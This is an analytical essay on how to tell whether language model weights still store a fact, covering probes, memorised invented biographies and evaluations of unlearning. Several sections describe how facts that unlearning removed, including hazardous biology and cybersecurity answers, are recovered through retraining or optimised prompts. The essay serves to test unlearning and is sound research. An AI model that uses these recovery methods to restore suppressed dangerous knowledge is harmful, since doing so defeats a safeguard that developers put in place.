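A probe can be wrong about a logic puzzle or a burglary because the right answer varies with the input, but a standing fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, is the same whatever the model is reading. A program that ignores the network and prints "Paris" is therefore always right, so by Demski's definition every network L-knows the capital of France, even one with random weights. V-information has the opposite problem. There is no uncertainty about a constant for a decoder to reduce, so even the best-trained network has zero V-information about France's capital.

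One approach is to ask how the weights would differ if the fact had been different. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a different founding year would have changed the training text, and through it the weights, in a predictable way, then the weights contain information about the year. Formally, the weights θ contain no information about the answer Y if and only if their mutual information, I(θ; Y), is 0. This definition treats a fixed fact as a variable, but it is impractical to test directly because that would mean training a large model twice for every question.

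A practical substitute is to test a whole family of facts. We use half the countries to build one decoder that takes any country's name and returns its capital, then test it on the other half. The program that prints "Paris" fails this test, and so does a table that lists only the first half. But a decoder could succeed on new countries without getting their capitals from the network. It may already contain some capitals, as a language model would. It may also exploit a pattern, and produce "Kuwait City" because its examples included Mexico City, Guatemala City and Panama City. Many experimenters therefore invent the facts and assign them at random.

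Random facts also let researchers calculate how well a model could predict without knowing any of them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small networks on biographies of invented people. They calculated the loss of an ideal predictor that has the frequency of each birthplace or employer but no information about any individual. A network with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people. The networks reached this baseline early in training and stayed there for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues tested them on new sentences about people from the training data, because remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is different from knowing the fact.

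### Memorised biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that the difference can be extreme. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. They trained networks from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all these people. Then they fine-tuned the networks (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on questions and answers about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half, so the fine-tuning acts as a decoder built on some facts and tested on others.

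When each person had a single biography, with the details always in the same order, a network with 124 million weights memorised the text almost perfectly. As it read a biography, it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, and the birth date always came straight after the name. A network more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Varying the text made an enormous difference:

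| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable from the name |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.7% | About 2% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, with the same wording but shuffled sentences | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five, with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The last column comes from a probe that tried to predict the first token of the employer's name from the activations just before the first detail, when the network had processed the person's name but none of the facts. The probe was linear, apart from a small trainable adjustment to the network's input. Always guessing the most common first token would have been right 1.5% of the time.

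With a single biography, the probe could recover the employer only at the word just before it, after the network had processed the birth date, birthplace, university and field of study. The weights had linked the employer to the preceding text instead of to Anya. Shuffling the sentences varies the text before each fact but not the name, so the network predicts the facts better by linking them to the name.

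Both networks store Anya's employer by Deeb and Roger's standard, since their weights would have been different if her biography had named another company. The accounts of knowledge give different answers about whether the first network knows it. Someone who counts right answers will say no, unless they accept the first four or five sentences of the biography as a way of asking the question. The V-information is close to zero for linear decoders reading the name. But if the execution trace includes the weights, a program could give the network Anya's name, let it recite the biography and pick out the employer. The biographies average 73 tokens, which a network of this size can write in about 2³⁴ steps, so the running time would add only 34 to the program's complexity. On Christiano's account, the network uses the fact to lower its loss, but only when predicting that biography. It seems more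 accurate to say that the network stores the employer and can't retrieve it from the name than to answer yes or no.

Whether a network can retrieve one person's details also depends on its training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Real models are trained on text that describes famous people in many different wordings, which may help them retrieve facts about obscure people too. However, the invented celebrities' biographies had the same format as everyone else's, whereas obscure facts on the web often appear in a different format.

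### Retraining on some of the removed facts

The same question matters in practice when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by unlearning. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge is left. The memorised biographies are a clear counterexample.

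Deeb and Roger designed a better test. They made a model unlearn facts that can't be deduced from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They then retrained it on 628 of these facts and gave it multiple-choice questions about 157 others. The retraining couldn't teach the model the answers to those questions. But if unlearning had only taught it to suppress facts of this kind, retraining on some of them might make it stop suppressing the rest.

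They measured the result by

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. Llama 3 8B had learned three of the four sets of facts in its original training: dates of events, exam questions from various subjects, and questions about biology and cybersecurity that could help someone do harm. On these, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. The formula flatters the recovery a little, because it gives credit for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Subtracting the 25% that a guesser would get from both leaves 28 points out of 35, or 80%. That is still far more than a model without the facts could achieve.

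The fourth set consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, which is little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names had accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. A reviewer's question led them to remove the duplicates, and the finding changed.

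To check that their method could detect hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until the model got 98% right, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Unlearning had not changed the frozen layers, so the birthdays were still stored there, and retraining on some of the targeted birthdays brought accuracy on the remaining targeted ones back to 83%.

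### How much does the retraining teach?

We can treat the whole procedure as a decoder, a program that contains the training code and the 628 facts, takes the model's weights as input, and returns answers to new questions. The program is very long by Demski's measure, mainly because of the facts. Including them does no harm as long as they contain no information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best test score was 31.2%, but they report the highest score from several training runs, so some of the excess over 25% is probably luck.

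Other datasets don't pass this check. Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Feng, Xu and colleagues (*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, 2025) fine-tuned a model released before TOFU on questions about some of these authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it couldn't have stored anything about them. The answers must share patterns, like the capitals that end in "City". An unlearned model could improve in the same way without retaining any of the facts.

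Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about prompts. Earlier researchers had found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string might be supplying them. An efficient code would need only about 380 bits to reach that accuracy, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. But the earlier researchers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so the model itself was the only obvious source of the other answers.

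To show that a prompt can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model on the test answers, optimised a string on that copy, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may have helped the original use what it already knew. Optimising another string on a copy that had not seen the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

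Some recoveries are hard to explain as new learning. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining an unlearned model on five examples from outside the removed material raised its score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples are too few to teach a model hundreds of facts about biology, though they can show it how to answer.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which examples bring unlearned facts back. They made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names. Retraining on questions about the names of different authors worked better than retraining on other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. With one unlearning method, retraining on these other facts recovered none of the names, even though the examples contained them,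 while retraining on the names of different authors quickly recovered some. The recovered names are unlikely to come from a pattern shared by the authors, because an answer counted only if it gave the full name exactly.

This conflicts with *BLUR* (2025), which found that retraining text works better the more closely it relates to the removed subject. Yoon and colleagues point out that the more relevant training sets were also larger, so the model got more training. When they equalised the number of training steps, most of the advantage disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on one of two hazardous subjects, biology and cybersecurity, restored unlearned answers in the other. These results suggest that unlearning often adds something that blocks the answers,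 and that almost any further training can disturb this block.

### Facts that do not come back

Failure to recover a fact is much weaker evidence about what the weights store than success is. Fine-tuning failed to draw out most of the memorised biographies, although the networks could recite them. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing this for some facts might not help recover the rest. Retraining can also destroy the facts it is meant to reveal. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on facts about new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones.

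*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which the methods give conflicting results. After an edit meant to suppress a memorised secret, 50 steps of training on related text never raised the secret's probability above 0.26%, so by the standard of Deeb and Roger's test it appeared to be gone. But a probe still detected the memorisation perfectly, and training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) presents a method that kept accuracy on the removed facts below 40% through five rounds of retraining on similar material. Competing methods did worse, but this result likewise doesn't establish that the information has left the weights.

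*BLADE* (2026) retrains the model on the removed facts themselves. Relearning them does not alone show that they were still stored in the weights, since any model can learn facts that it is shown. The speed of relearning could still be informative, but only if compared with that of a model that never had the facts.

### One right answer in fifty

It takes less work to look for at least one right answer among 50 samples, which is the standard for latent knowledge in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. The study tested whether this method picks out facts that a model has partly stored. The facts were the codes that medical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for 2.8% of 800 terms. After the sampling, the researchers fine-tuned the model for 20 passes through all 800 examples.

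| | Latent terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |

The model learned latent terms at 2.7 times the rate of the others, after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. Terms with at least five right answers in 50 took one epoch to learn on average. So a rare right answer is some evidence about the weights. But the fine-tuning showed the model every code, and the model learned most of the other terms too, so this part of the study measures a head start in learning rather than recall.

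A second experiment, with codes for genes' functions and locations, comes closer to Deeb and Roger's design. The model was trained on 400 terms and tested on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point during training. Most of the 22 were latent, although only about 40 of the 379 were. Blind guessing can't explain the 40 or so latent terms, because the database has 39,354 terms and 50 random guesses would include the right code for only about one term in 800.

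Still, the 22 successes may add little to what sampling had already shown. A right answer in 50 samples is reasonable evidence that the weights favour that answer over thousands of others. If the right code is close behind the model's first choice, a small random change in the weights can put it ahead. The study checked after every epoch and counted any success, so one such change was enough. Changes in the other direction were also common. The model had given 43 codes correctly before training, and it got 24 of them wrong at least once afterwards.

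### From the training text to the answer

None of these methods shows that a real model's training text contained the fact. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check this in *LUMOS* because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched the text for names of people, places and other things, keeping the names that occurred exactly once, and had another model write four-choice questions from the passages containing them. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights answered 54% of these questions correctly, compared with 87% of questions about the most frequent names. The model with 32 billion weights answered 68% of the questions about the rare names correctly.

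A linear probe on the smaller model's activations separated correct from incorrect cases with a score of 84% for the rare names. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. But the gap between the probe's 84% and the model's 54% accuracy doesn't measure hidden knowledge, because telling right from wrong is a different task from choosing among four options. Ye and colleagues accept that the two numbers aren't comparable, so they compare rankings across their test conditions and find that rare names rank much higher on the probe's score than on accuracy. Part of this difference could arise because the probe detects the model's uncertainty.

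For comparison, Ye and colleagues asked about events that happened after the models' release. The smaller model's accuracy was about 33% and the probe's score was between 61% and 64%. This supports the idea that the probe responds to something learned from the training text. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because they discarded every question about recent events that any of three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts. They report that a gap in accuracy remains without this filter, though its size varies.

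They are also wrong to take it as confirmation that a fact has gone from the weights when a model that has read the fact answers wrongly and its activations show little sign of the right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes found almost no sign of the employer at people's names, yet the network could recite those people's biographies. If the training text is public, a simple further check is to give the model the words that came just before the fact in the original passage and see whether it completes them correctly more often than a model that never read the passage.
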